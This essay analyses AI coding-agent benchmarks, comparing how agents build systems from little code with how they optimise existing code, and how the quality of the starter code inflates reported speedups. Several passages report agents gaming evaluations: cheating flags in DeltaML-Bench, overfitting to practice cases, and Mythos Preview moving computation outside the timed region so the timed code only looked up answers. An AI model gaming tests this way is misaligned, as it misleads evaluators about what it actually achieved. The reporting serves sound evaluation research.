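Inference was by far the hardest task for the other ten agents. They averaged about 15 percent of SGLang's income, compared with roughly 70 percent of the human score across the other five tasks. Six of their engines scored zero. An engine counted only if it completed nearly all its requests properly and reached 95 percent of the reference accuracy on a set of math problems. Two engines ran out of memory, one crashed as the accuracy test began, and one was too slow to finish it.

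The other two failed engines did part of the job well. Kimi K3 in Codex built one that would have earned $2.70 per GPU-hour but answered only 74 percent of the mathematics problems correctly. The engine from GLM 5.3 in Codex kept working on requests from clients that had disconnected, and all 560 requests in the accuracy test timed out in the queue behind them. An agent that starts from SGLang would be much less likely to have these failures, because a mature engine already handles memory limits and lost connections.

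### How Opus 5.5 built its systems

Zhou and colleagues read the full records of Opus 5.5's work and found similar habits across the six tasks. The agent measured the hardware's speed before it chose a design. It got a complete system running early, then improved it against a test of its own that tracked the official score. In pre-training, for example, its main run started after 44 minutes.

That run used about half as much computation as the human recipe. Opus 5.5 trained a smaller model, with 0.68 billion parameters instead of 1.07 billion (excluding the tables that represent individual tokens), on 21.6 billion tokens instead of 31.4 billion. It also used a newer optimizer called Muon, smaller batches, and a longer final reduction in the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues consider these three choices plausible reasons for the better result but did not test them separately.

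The agents' pre-training results differed mostly because of engineering. The supplied compiler did not support the GB300 GPUs. Five agents patched it and reached between 795 and 923 trillion operations per second on each GPU, while the five others that submitted a model left the code in eager mode and reached between 307 and 513. An agent that only adjusted the settings of the nanoGPT code would have missed the largest gain available.

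In mid-training, Opus 5.5 won because of how it chose and prepared its data. It drew 97 percent of its training tokens from worked reasoning and put every example in the format used by the later reinforcement learning stage and the final tests. In the PRISM mixture, more than half of the tokens are raw web text and code. Reinforcement learning in this setting mostly taught models to answer in the right format, so a model that already did so had a large advantage.

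For inference, Opus 5.5 wrote an engine that splits the model across four GPUs and reuses earlier computation when a conversation continues. It also guesses one token ahead and uses the main model to check the guess. In the final test, the engine completed 983 requests, compared with 705 for SGLang, although both generated text at almost the same median speed. The difference came mainly from waiting times. Opus 5.5's engine prioritized requests that needed little new computation, whereas SGLang processed new requests in order of arrival. Nine out of ten requests received their first token within 0.48 seconds from Opus 5.5's engine and within 12 seconds from SGLang.

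Much of this work was incremental optimization. During development, faster kernels raised the engine's income from $7.23 to $8.08 per GPU-hour, and guessing a token ahead later raised it from $8.42 to $9.72. These figures come from practice traffic, not the final test, but they suggest that the engine was already close to SGLang's level before its last rounds of improvement. An agent that starts with minimal code has to be good at both building and improving to beat a mature system.

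A side experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol compares rebuilding with patching more directly. Working alone on the inference task, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the naive server with its own engine within the first hour and eventually earned $9.70 per GPU-hour. Zhou and colleagues then required it to delegate at least five pieces of work to subagents, additional copies that handle parts of the job. It kept the naive server's model code, assigned the subagents small patches to that code, and earned $2.09 per GPU-hour. Patching may not explain the whole difference, because coordination also took time and the agent completed only 8 full-length tests instead of 21. Still, an agent can evidently do worse by improving poor code than by replacing it.

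### How little code is minimal

The agents in Singularity-Bench rarely start with nothing, though their starting points are small compared with the finished systems. The nanoGPT codebase already trains a language model, and the naive server can answer requests. In the cluster task, the agents run models through vLLM, a mature inference engine, and write only the policy that decides which model runs where and when.

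The mid-training task had the most mature starting code, because agents received Megatron-LM, the same training software that the human baseline uses. They had to write a missing converter for the model's file format, but otherwise competed mostly on data and training choices. Opus 5.5 had its largest margin on this task. Without mid-training, Singularity-Bench would still support the conclusion that Opus 5.5 can build complex systems, but Opus 5.5's average lead over the human systems would be about half as large.

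The source code of nanoGPT, SGLang and Megatron-LM is public, so the models have presumably seen much of it in training, and blocking internet access doesn't remove that knowledge. Success when starting from a minimal codebase is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can write and integrate a familiar kind of system than that it could design one with no public example.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

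In an improvement task, an agent's score usually starts at the baseline, while in a building task it starts at zero. Suppose an agent makes the toy training script 1.5 times faster in 70 percent of its runs and breaks it in the other 30 percent. If the evaluator falls back on the original script after a failure, the agent's average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.35. If the agent instead has to write the script itself, and produces an equally fast one just as often, its average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.05, because there is no original to fall back on. The difference of 0.3 comes entirely from the scoring rule.

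The starting level differs even among the six tasks of Singularity-Bench. In post-training, the original model scores 0.384, or 71 percent of the human score, before the agent trains it, while a failed inference engine scores zero. What the ten weaker agents started with therefore partly explains the difference between their results on inference and on the other tasks.

Benchmarks also set very different thresholds for success. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up complete programs, sets a target of 1.25 times the original speed. Among runs in which the agent made the program do more work in parallel, 62.9 percent reached that target with correct results. An agent could easily pass that threshold and still fall far short of SGLang, even if it were just as good at building code as at improving it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks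 Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that scores on three optimization benchmarks can reflect each benchmark's scoring rules and unstable running times as well as the agents' ability.

The amount of feedback differs as well. In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues give the agent two practice cases for each building or editing task, but an average of 22 for each optimization task. Building runs that scored at least 90 points on their practice cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In some of these runs, the agent had fitted its work to the two practice cases and neglected the other requirements. When Wang and colleagues added practice cases, the scores changed but stayed low, so sparse feedback is only part of the explanation.

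An optimization task also gives agents a metric to improve, while building a system often requires them to decide what to measure. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents build a solution for a business client and can write their own internal benchmark to improve it. Claude Opus 5 scored 45 percent with this optimization step and 56 percent without it. Agents tended to reach the maximum score on their own benchmarks early, and to measure improvements there that didn't appear in the final evaluation. They might well have improved the same code if given a reliable test.

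Some failures in building tasks have little to do with an agent's ability to build. MiniMax M3 in Codex failed the pre-training task because it wrote a malformed command after 53 minutes. The harness treated the command as the end of the session and stopped the training before the program had saved a model. In an optimization task with a fallback, the same mistake would have left the agent at the baseline. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make such an error, so a difference in time budgets can look like a difference in ability.

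A general system can also lose to a narrower one. SGLang has to serve many models on many kinds of hardware, while Opus 5.5's engine had to serve one model on one machine with one kind of traffic. Zhou and colleagues ran SGLang with its published settings for that model, which included no scheduling policy designed for these requests. Specialization can be a worthwhile goal, and *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) describes VibeServe, a system that uses AI to create inference software for a particular combination of model, hardware and workload. But beating SGLang under these conditions doesn't mean the agent could build a replacement that offers all of SGLang's features and serves all its users.

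The same result doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would have done better if it had started from SGLang's code. Since waiting times accounted for much of its advantage, it might have matched or exceeded $11.52 by changing SGLang's scheduler and using the remaining hours for smaller improvements. Or it might instead have spent those hours trying to understand a large, unfamiliar codebase. Singularity-Bench has no runs that could settle this.

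### An experiment with several starting points

An experiment would settle the question if it kept the goal and the evaluator fixed and changed only the starting code. AutoExperiment came close by deleting different numbers of functions, but its agents had to restore known results and could not exceed them. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that scores implementation and performance separately and gives every task the same harness, a 20-hour limit and five runs. This removes several confounds, but the implementation and performance tasks still have different goals, so a gap between the two scores could reflect only a difference in task difficulty.

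An inexpensive version of this test could use Kaggle competitions. For each of its Kaggle tasks, *OPT-BENCH* (2026) supplies a working but mediocre solution that an AI agent wrote and four experts refined. MLE-bench supplies only the data. Researchers could run agents on one set of competitions, provide the OPT-BENCH solution in half of the runs, and grade all runs against the same medal thresholds. However, Kaggle solutions are usually small programs, and the claimed weakness concerns large systems.

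The inference task from Singularity-Bench would be a stronger test. One group of agents would start with an empty directory, a second with the naive server, a third with a simple engine that already uses all four GPUs, and a fourth with SGLang. All four groups would need the same GPUs, time limit, libraries, documentation, practice traffic and validation command. The evaluator would report income on one scale, and a broken submission would earn zero even if the agent had started with SGLang. Submitting each piece of starting code unchanged would show how much it earns without any work by the agent.

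As in AIRS-Bench, the researchers should report the rate of valid engines separately from the income those engines earn. If agents that start with an empty directory rarely finish but do well when they succeed, they need to become more reliable. If they nearly always finish but earn far less than agents that started with SGLang, their designs or their speed hold them back. A second set of runs with a longer time limit would help to separate these two causes, because a difference that disappears after 48 hours comes from speed.

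Human experts would also have to do the task from each starting point. Almost anyone will produce a better engine in 12 hours with SGLang than with an empty directory, so earning more when given more code is not by itself a weakness of AI agents. If agents are especially good at improving code, they should compare better with the experts when both start from SGLang than when both start from nothing. They are not especially good at improving code if the ratio of their income to the experts' stays the same across the four starting points, even if both earn much more with SGLang.

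The agents' part of this experiment needs a modest amount of compute by the standards of the field. Testing three agents five times from each of four starting points takes 60 runs. Each run uses four GPUs for 12 hours, so the total is 2,880 GPU-hours before the final tests, compared with about 4,000 for the main results of Singularity-Bench. The experts would probably be harder to arrange. Even three experts working once from each starting point would need 144 hours in total, and they would carry over what they learned from one attempt to the next. Using different experts for each starting point would avoid that problem, but the researchers would then need enough of them to average out differences in skill.

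## Choosing between a single script and a large codebase

A designer who supplies a working system also has to decide how large it should be, because the size determines how much the agent has to do before it can make its first useful edit. An agent that starts from SGLang has much less code to write than one that starts from an empty directory, but it has to read far more.

An agent given one self-contained script, like the toy training script, can read all of it, run it, and start changing it within minutes. In a research repository, the agent first has to find out which files the experiment uses, get the libraries and data to work together, and check whether the code still produces the published result. A production system often consists of several programs that run at the same time and wait for one another. The agent may not be able to tell from the code why such a system is slow, so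 it has to build and run the system, send it realistic traffic, and measure how long each part takes.

### What a small script makes easy

The best-known small task is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits a single file that contains the whole language model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not change a second file, which prepares the data and evaluates the model. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and measures its validation loss in bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how the model divides text into tokens. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. A change stays only if it lowers the loss. FML-bench used this loop as one of its agents.

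Short training runs let the agent learn quickly from its mistakes and let researchers repeat the whole test. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on autoresearch, with three 24-hour runs each. Claude Opus 4.6, editing the training file freely, completed about 300 experiments per run and lowered the loss from 0.991 to 0.977 on average. The best classical optimizer matched that result. Because the agent can edit only the training file, a reviewer can also trace each gain to a few edited lines.

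Autoresearch is a simplified version of *nanochat*, Karpathy's repository for training small chat models. Unlike autoresearch, nanochat keeps the model, the optimizer and the data loader in separate files, can train on eight GPUs, and includes later stages such as fine-tuning and a chat interface. One nanochat setting, the number of layers, determines the model's width, its learning rates and the length of its training. Karpathy accepts a change to nanochat only if it works for every number of layers, but an agent in autoresearch can choose a value that suits only the model it is training. The agent also has few other parts to break, hardly any dependencies to discover, and never has to wait a day for a result.

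The five-minute limit also ties the results to the hardware, as Karpathy acknowledges, because a faster GPU gets more training done in the same time. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three small training programs. The agents lowered the loss by 0.81 percent on one, cut the running time by 4.59 percent on another, and raised the test score of a 12-layer nanochat model by 38.7 percent. Part of the nanochat gain came from speeding up attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The supplied code computed it slowly on the team's GPUs, and once an agent fixed this, the model could train on more text in the time allowed. The same fix would probably help little on a machine where the original code already ran fast.

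### Whether small-model gains carry over to larger models

Karpathy let a private version of autoresearch work on a 12-layer model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11 percent. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that the larger model had 24 layers and that, on eight GPUs, the time it needed to match the test score of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

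This gain is well outside the noise. Seven identical runs of the previous program scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, even though Karpathy had shortened the training. He did not shorten it further because the validation loss was by then only just below the previous program's. The changes therefore cut training time by 11 percent without worsening either measure.

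The spread among identical runs also points to a weakness in autoresearch's rule of accepting a change after one run. Validation loss varies less than the test score, but over hundreds of experiments a few useless changes will probably pass by luck. Repeated runs on a larger model, like Karpathy's, are a good check on the final program, but they don't show which of the 20 changes helped.

Some settings tuned on a small model do not suit a larger one. Karpathy tuned nanochat's original batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) on a 12-layer model. It was about half a million tokens, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch size and shortening training slightly cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Karpathy then replaced the fixed value with a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers. An agent rewarded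 only for its results on a 12-layer model has no reason to look for such a formula.

Going from 12 to 24 layers is also a small step compared with going to a frontier model. Karpathy expects the approach to work at frontier companies, but said it would be "a lot more complex at scale." The training code in autoresearch is only 630 lines long, and a frontier company's is orders of magnitude larger. METR (2026) lists the nanochat speedups among anecdotes about autonomous contributions to AI research. In a second anecdote, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19 percent performance gain after autoresearch ran 37 experiments overnight on a company model. As with Anthropic's 4× threshold, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how good the starting point was.

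### Research repositories

ResearchGym uses repositories from five papers that received distinctions at machine learning conferences in 2025, and withholds each paper's own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues installed the libraries, confirmed that the starter code ran, and put the withheld methods back to check that they reproduced the published scores. A broken repository is therefore unlikely to be the reason an agent fails.

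In ResearchGym, an agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 for each run. It beat the best supplied baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5 percent of the subtasks. The successful run was on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models, where the agent also beat the human researchers' withheld method. ResearchGym scores this task by averaging two measures, and the agent beat the human method on only one of them. It scored 0.589 on that measure, compared with 0.463 for the human method, but 0.525 on the other, below both the human method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573).

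Most of the other results missed by a wide margin. In one task, a model has to learn new categories of images without forgetting old ones. The baseline's accuracy was 86.8 percent and the human method's was 88.0 percent, so there was little room for improvement. The agent averaged 30.8 percent, and even its best run, at 80.4 percent, was below the baseline.

To find out what limited the agent's performance, Garikaparthi and colleagues continued the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. They also gave the agent a short description of the idea behind the withheld method. With this hint it averaged 53 percent of the human score, compared with 39 percent without it. It still usually failed to beat the baseline, so lack of a good idea was not the main problem. In the task on learning new categories, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached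 only 78.5 percent and ran out of time after five of ten subtasks.

A newer model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better in a different harness (Codex) with up to twice the time and money. It completed 63 percent of the subtasks and averaged 62 percent of the human score. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code averaged 24 percent, largely because it produced no valid result on three of the five main tasks.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) leaves its repositories much closer to the state in which researchers published them. Each of the 48 tasks gives the agent a paper, its code, its dataset and its published result, which the agent has to improve on. Moukpe and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two harnesses. Modular is a general-purpose harness they adapted from METR's work on RE-Bench. ARG, their own harness, explores several lines of work, returns to earlier versions when one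 fails, and analyzes its errors. Each agent had either four runs of up to 6 hours per task or two runs of up to 12.

| Model and harness | Success, 6-hour runs | Flagged for cheating, 6-hour runs | Success, 12-hour runs | Flagged for cheating, 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
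| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |

Switching the harness from Modular to ARG raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4 to 33.9 percent, with the same repositories and time limit. Disqualifications explain only part of this. Even if every flagged run had been an honest success, GPT-5 would have reached about 20 percent in Modular. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from ARG and did slightly worse with it in the longer runs, where it stopped after 0.8 hours on average. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often their audit flags honest runs or misses cheating, so the zeros in the table may not mean that ARG prevents cheating.

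A typical task saw little improvement, and in six of the eight configurations the median task showed none. In every configuration, the five best tasks supplied between 58 and 98 percent of the total gain. Any improvement on the published number, however small, counts as a success, so some successes may be due to a favorable random seed.

The repositories in DeltaML-Bench are not a representative sample of research code. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 candidates. Workers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each and discarded those with missing modules, inaccessible data or training that would not start. An agent in a real research group would sometimes have to work with repositories like these. The workers also checked only that training began, not that it led to the published result. In some tasks, the supplied code may fall well short of the published number on the benchmark's machines,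 and the agent then has to make up that difference before its own ideas can improve on the published result.

### Production and distributed systems

The October 2026 study *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* tests agents on microservices, which are applications made of separate programs that communicate over a network. The benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, contains 65 tasks based on seven such applications, including a hotel reservation site and a bank. Its designers first searched more than 10,000 changes to open-source microservices for genuine improvements in how the services work together, but found only 15 they could use. They therefore added known design faults to working applications, for example by making services exchange many small messages where one would do. An agent's score is the percentage of the added delay it removes.

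The 44 percent success rate given above comes from 1,755 attempts by three models, each run in three harnesses. The best combination, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, removed 42 percent of the added delay on average. Of the 982 attempts that scored zero, nearly half produced code that worked correctly and broke no rules but brought no measurable improvement. In these attempts, the agents could write the code but changed the wrong part of the system.

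Reading the code can mislead an agent. In one application with 13 services, a lock allowed only one request at a time to perform a series of five cache reads. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked at this code and left it alone, commenting, "The 5 individual gets are cheap." Each read was fast when only one user was active, but under heavy traffic every request had to wait for the lock, which was the main reason the application had become 141 times slower. The agent fixed two lesser problems within nine minutes and scored zero.

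The study then gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a tool that sends traffic to the application and records where each request spends its time. The average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, and the share of attempts with any gain rose from 45.6 to 58.5 percent. The agent attempted each task only once with the tool, but its average was well above those of the three runs without it, which ranged from 37.9 to 40.2. On one task for the hotel site, the agent had scored 0, 0 and 75.3 without the tool. With it, the agent found that one path through a shared database took 22.2 seconds instead of 10.8 milliseconds, fixed that path, and scored 88.8. Scores fell on two of the seven applications, so measurements don't always lead an agent to the right fix.

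The agents without the tool could already run a script that simulated traffic, but their instructions did not tell them to measure anything. Some of the improvement may therefore come from prompting the agent to measure, and an extra sentence in the instructions might produce part of the same gain. Human reviewers who observed the running applications found the added fault in 81.5 percent of cases, so the necessary evidence was usually available.

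Φ-Bench, which Ding and colleagues built from the software that trains and runs language models, has 85 tasks. In 55 of them, the agent works on a single file that contains a GPU kernel. The others are the multi-file changes and whole-system optimizations described earlier. Larger tasks were not always harder. All eight models did worse on multi-file changes than on kernels, but Claude Opus 5, which had the highest overall score (36.5 percent), scored 62.9 percent on whole-system optimization, where it could edit the entire repository. That is well above its score on kernels, which was about 37 percent if the overall score is a plain average over tasks.

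The difference probably has more to do with feedback and scoring than with size. The whole-system tasks allowed 16 submissions, but each kernel task allowed only one, because an agent with repeated feedback might exploit cached results instead of improving the kernel. Scoring on the multi-file tasks was mostly all-or-nothing. Ding and colleagues also found that the stronger models tested their ideas in small local runs before drawing conclusions. An agent that does this gets some of the quick feedback that autoresearch provides by design.

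All of these tasks ran on a single GPU, so even the whole-system tasks don't test whether an agent can work on a training program that runs on thousands. A large repository also doesn't guarantee a difficult search. *ServerBench* (2026) describes ISO-Bench, in which agents optimize parts of vLLM and SGLang and compete with experts' improvements. Both engines are large, but as Ding and colleagues point out, ISO-Bench usually identifies the slow component for the agent.

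*InferenceBench* (2026) supplies no starter code, but nearly every agent ends up using a large codebase. The agent has two hours and one GPU to set up a server that runs a given language model as fast as possible, and it may install any software. In 169 of 180 runs, the agent chose vLLM. Its task was then largely to choose good settings for vLLM, a mature program whose code it mostly did not need to read.

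The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the model 8.08 times faster than a simple PyTorch server, averaged over four kinds of workload. vLLM with its default settings was 4.05 times faster, and an ordinary search program that tried different vLLM settings for two hours reached 11.53 times. On the workload with many simultaneous requests, every agent did worse on average than default vLLM, which was 48.7 times faster than the baseline, compared with 33.9 times for the best agent.

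In InferenceBench, agents mentioned most of the relevant techniques in nearly every run, but the median run tried only one set of vLLM options other than the default. Only 65 percent of runs ended with a valid server. In 10 percent the server failed, and some agents submitted a broken server after measuring a good one earlier. The benchmark counts a failed run as no improvement, so a reliable model could rank above a stronger one. Newer models have since overtaken the newest ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a current agent could easily save its best working version before trying another.

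### How much of the difference comes from size

Agents usually improve a small training script and often fail to improve a repository or a distributed system. The tests differ in many ways besides codebase size, so these results don't establish that agents can't handle large codebases.

The number of attempts may be the most important difference. In Karpathy's two-day run, 20 of 700 experiments led to an improvement, or about 3 percent. Ning and colleagues report a similar rate, 45 improvements in 1,197 trials. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym took 99 minutes on average to make its first attempt at the main subtask and averaged only 8.4 attempts per 12-hour run. If each attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, about 23 percent of those runs would produce at least one improvement. An agent on autoresearch makes 144 attempts in 12 hours, which would almost guarantee an improvement at the same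 success rate.

If each run had a 23 percent chance of success, the chance of one success or none in 15 runs would be about 12 percent. ResearchGym's result is therefore lower than expected at that rate, but not by enough to show that each attempt was less likely to succeed. The comparison is rough, because an attempt in ResearchGym usually involves a whole new method, while one in autoresearch may change a single number. Still, slow experiments alone could make agents look much worse in research repositories.

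Agents also need experiment results in a usable form. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried a version of their agent that could run several jobs at once. On a reinforcement learning task, it started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed that the jobs had failed and canceled them after 52 minutes. In another run, an agent checked a job more than 55 times without noticing that it had stalled. A progress message every minute might have prevented both mistakes without making the repository any smaller.

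Ning and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on a single small program. With access to records of earlier trials, their agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials and lowered the loss by 0.73 percent. Without them, the agents found three and lowered it by 0.33 percent. The researchers ran each setup only once, but the difference is large, and the size of the code cannot explain it.

Some of the low scores on large systems come from testing weaker models. MicroPerf-Bench used GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none of which was among the strongest models available. On Φ-Bench, they scored 21.9, 16.1 and 13.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5 scored 36.5 percent. A stronger model would probably raise the 44 percent success rate on MicroPerf-Bench, perhaps by a lot. Similarly, the DeltaML-Bench results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are weak evidence of what current models can do in a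 research repository.

The harness has a less consistent effect. Changing it more than tripled GPT-5's success rate on DeltaML-Bench but made no statistically significant difference on MicroPerf-Bench. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up ordinary software, reports that switching harnesses can substantially change which tasks a model does well on, even when its average score stays almost the same. A comparison of small and large codebases should therefore use the same harness for both, and preferably be repeated with other harnesses.

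The strongest evidence that codebase size itself matters is that agents have trouble finding the right place to edit. In RExBench, hints about where to look helped Claude Opus 4.5 considerably, although the number of files made no significant difference. In MicroPerf-Bench, many agents made correct changes in the wrong place. A designer can measure this effect by naming the relevant files or the slow component in half of the runs. If agents with this information do as well in a large system as in a small script, their difficulty is finding where to edit. If they still do worse, they probably have trouble with side effects or with getting the system to run.

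Karpathy's two programs would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run the same agents on autoresearch and on the full nanochat repository, with the same 12-layer model, GPUs, five-minute runs and measure of validation loss. Any difference in their results would then come from nanochat's additional code. The researchers should also apply the final changes from both groups to a 24-layer model. Agents working in nanochat, where one setting controls the size of the whole model, might find fewer improvements but lose fewer of them on the larger model.

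## Setting the strength of the starting code

Two programs of the same size can differ greatly in quality, and an agent that starts from the worse one will usually report a larger speedup. Suppose an agent in the toy task submits a script that takes 240 seconds. If the designer supplied the 600-second script as both starting code and baseline, the speedup is 600/240 = 2.5. If the designer used the 1,200-second script for both, the same submission scores 5. Measured against the expert's 300-second script, it scores 1.25.

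### Slack and gain

When the starter code is also the baseline, a speedup is the product of two factors. One is the slack in the starter code, meaning its running time divided by that of good code for the same task. The other is the agent's gain over good code, meaning the running time of the good code divided by that of the submission:

starter time / submission time = (starter time / good time) × (good time / submission time)

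With the expert's script as the good code, the 600-second starter has a slack of 2 and the 240-second submission has a gain of 1.25, so the speedup is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. A submission that takes 400 seconds has a gain of 0.75 and a speedup of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, so it is faster than the starter but slower than the expert's script.

The speedup alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from slack in the starting code. An agent could reach 50× by taking code that was 50 times slower than ordinary professional code and bringing it up to that standard. It could also reach 50× by starting with code 5 times slower than that standard and making it 10 times faster than the standard. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how fast a good program for the same task runs.

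Even when the starting code has a lot of slack, the agent has to find the waste and remove it without breaking the program, and weak agents often fail at this. But removing slack only shows that the agent can do what a competent engineer already could.

The split also depends on which program counts as good. If the expert writes a 200-second version a week later, the starter's slack rises from 2 to 3 and the 240-second submission's gain falls from 1.25 to 0.83, although neither the starter nor the submission has changed. Anyone who divides a speedup this way therefore has to say whose code sets the standard, and preferably how long they worked on it.

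### Anthropic's training test

The best-known example is the CPU training task from Anthropic's suite. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on the automation of AI research, describes it as a miniature research loop in which the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic concludes that in this part of research Claude went from very helpful to "superhuman" in under a year.

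In a footnote to the essay, Anthropic cautions that starter code with more room for improvement allows a larger speedup, and that readers should not expect real training runs to speed up by the same factor. It advises them to compare models with each other and with people rather than focus on the absolute speedup.

If the expert's 4× solution counts as good code, the starter has a slack of 4, and Mythos Preview's 52× speedup splits into 4 × 13. If the model had started from code that was already four times faster and ended with the same program, the reported speedup would have been 13×. Opus 4's average speedup splits into 4 × 0.75, so its average program was slower than the expert's. Anthropic says that Opus 4's best runs did pass 4×, as did the best runs of Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged only 1.875×.

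A 13-fold gain over an expert is remarkable, but the expert spent at most one long working day on the program. A company that spends heavily on training has far more reason to optimize its code than the author of a test has to optimize a reference solution. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, and his agent still cut its training time by 11 percent. The programs and the agents differ too much for a direct comparison, but 11 percent is probably a better guide than 52× to what an agent can save on code that people already care about.

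A large multiple on this test also doesn't mean that research as a whole speeds up by a similar factor. In the system card that reported Mythos Preview's score, Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic's technical staff put the boost to their own productivity at about 4× on average. Research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and faster coding doesn't supply that.

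### Why models remain comparable

The starter's running time appears in every model's speedup, so it cancels when one speedup is divided by another. Mythos Preview's speedup of 52 divided by Opus 4's 3 is about 17, so Mythos Preview's programs ran about 17 times faster than Opus 4's. If the starter had been twice as slow and each model had ended with the same programs as before, the scores would have been 104 and 6, and the ratio would still be about 17. The same applies to the comparison with the human expert.

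This works only if the test's other conditions stay the same, but the processors varied in Anthropic's original runs. Anthropic's June 2026 rerun used one fixed processor type and roughly 30 trials per model. For each trial, Anthropic divided the starter code's training time by the fastest time the model achieved with all correctness tests passing. It then averaged these speedups. The last column of the table shows the new result divided by 4, which gives a rough gain over the expert's code.

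| Model | Earlier runs | Fixed processor | Gain over the expert's 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | 8.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 60.81× | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | 12.7 |
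| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× | 8.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× | 17.4 |

The new runs change some conclusions. Opus 4, which had seemed to fall well short of the expert, nearly reaches the 4× threshold on the fixed processor. Sonnet 4.6 now leads Opus 4.6, which it trailed in the earlier runs. Progress still looks rapid, since the ratio between Mythos Preview and Opus 4 only falls from 17 to 15. The last column is less certain because Anthropic doesn't say whether it also timed the expert's solution on the new configuration, where the expert's code might be 3 or 5 times faster than the starter.

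The June card lists Mythos Preview's earlier result as 42.42×, but the model's own card, from April, gives 51.91×. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Using the June figure would reduce the improvement over Opus 4 in the earlier runs from 17-fold to 14-fold.

Even with the same starter code and machine, the score depends on more than the ability to optimize code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on average. Anthropic found from the transcripts that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up work because it judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so a user who told Opus 4.8 to keep going might see a much smaller difference between the two models.

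A false measurement can also inflate the speedup when the code is no faster. In some trials, Mythos Preview noticed that the test called one function outside the timed part of the program. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded trials with such problems from the final scores and had people check the highest-scoring trials by hand. Starting code that leaves so much room for improvement makes cheating harder to notice, because when 50× is an ordinary result, a reviewer can't dismiss a number merely because it looks too good.

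The ratio of two speedups also doesn't show how much harder the faster program was to write. For the training task, unlike the kernel task, Anthropic has published no estimates of human effort beyond 4×, so the number of hours an expert would need to reach 13×, 52× or 70× is unknown.

### Starting from the expert's code

The calculation that turns 52× into 13× assumes that a model would finish with the same program whichever code it received. Anthropic has since tested something close to this. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it added a harder version of the training task that starts from the already optimized reference code. Anthropic reports results for two models on both versions:

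| Model | From the original starter | From the reference code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 8.36× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54× | 14.19× |

Better starting code cut the reported speedup by a factor of 8.3 for Mythos 5 and 4.8 for Opus 5. A reader who didn't know which models were tested might think the results in the right-hand column came from a much weaker generation of models.

If only the slack had changed, both models' scores would have fallen by the same factor, the speed of the reference code relative to the original starter. They fell by quite different factors, so at least one model must have finished with a different program. If the reference code is four times faster than the original starter, as in the earlier description of the task, Mythos 5's programs ended up about 4 × 8.36 = 33 times faster than the original starter, and Opus 5's about 57 times faster. Both models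 had reached nearly 70 times when they began with the slower code, so both apparently finished with slower programs after a better start. Mythos 5's programs took about twice as long to run as its earlier ones.

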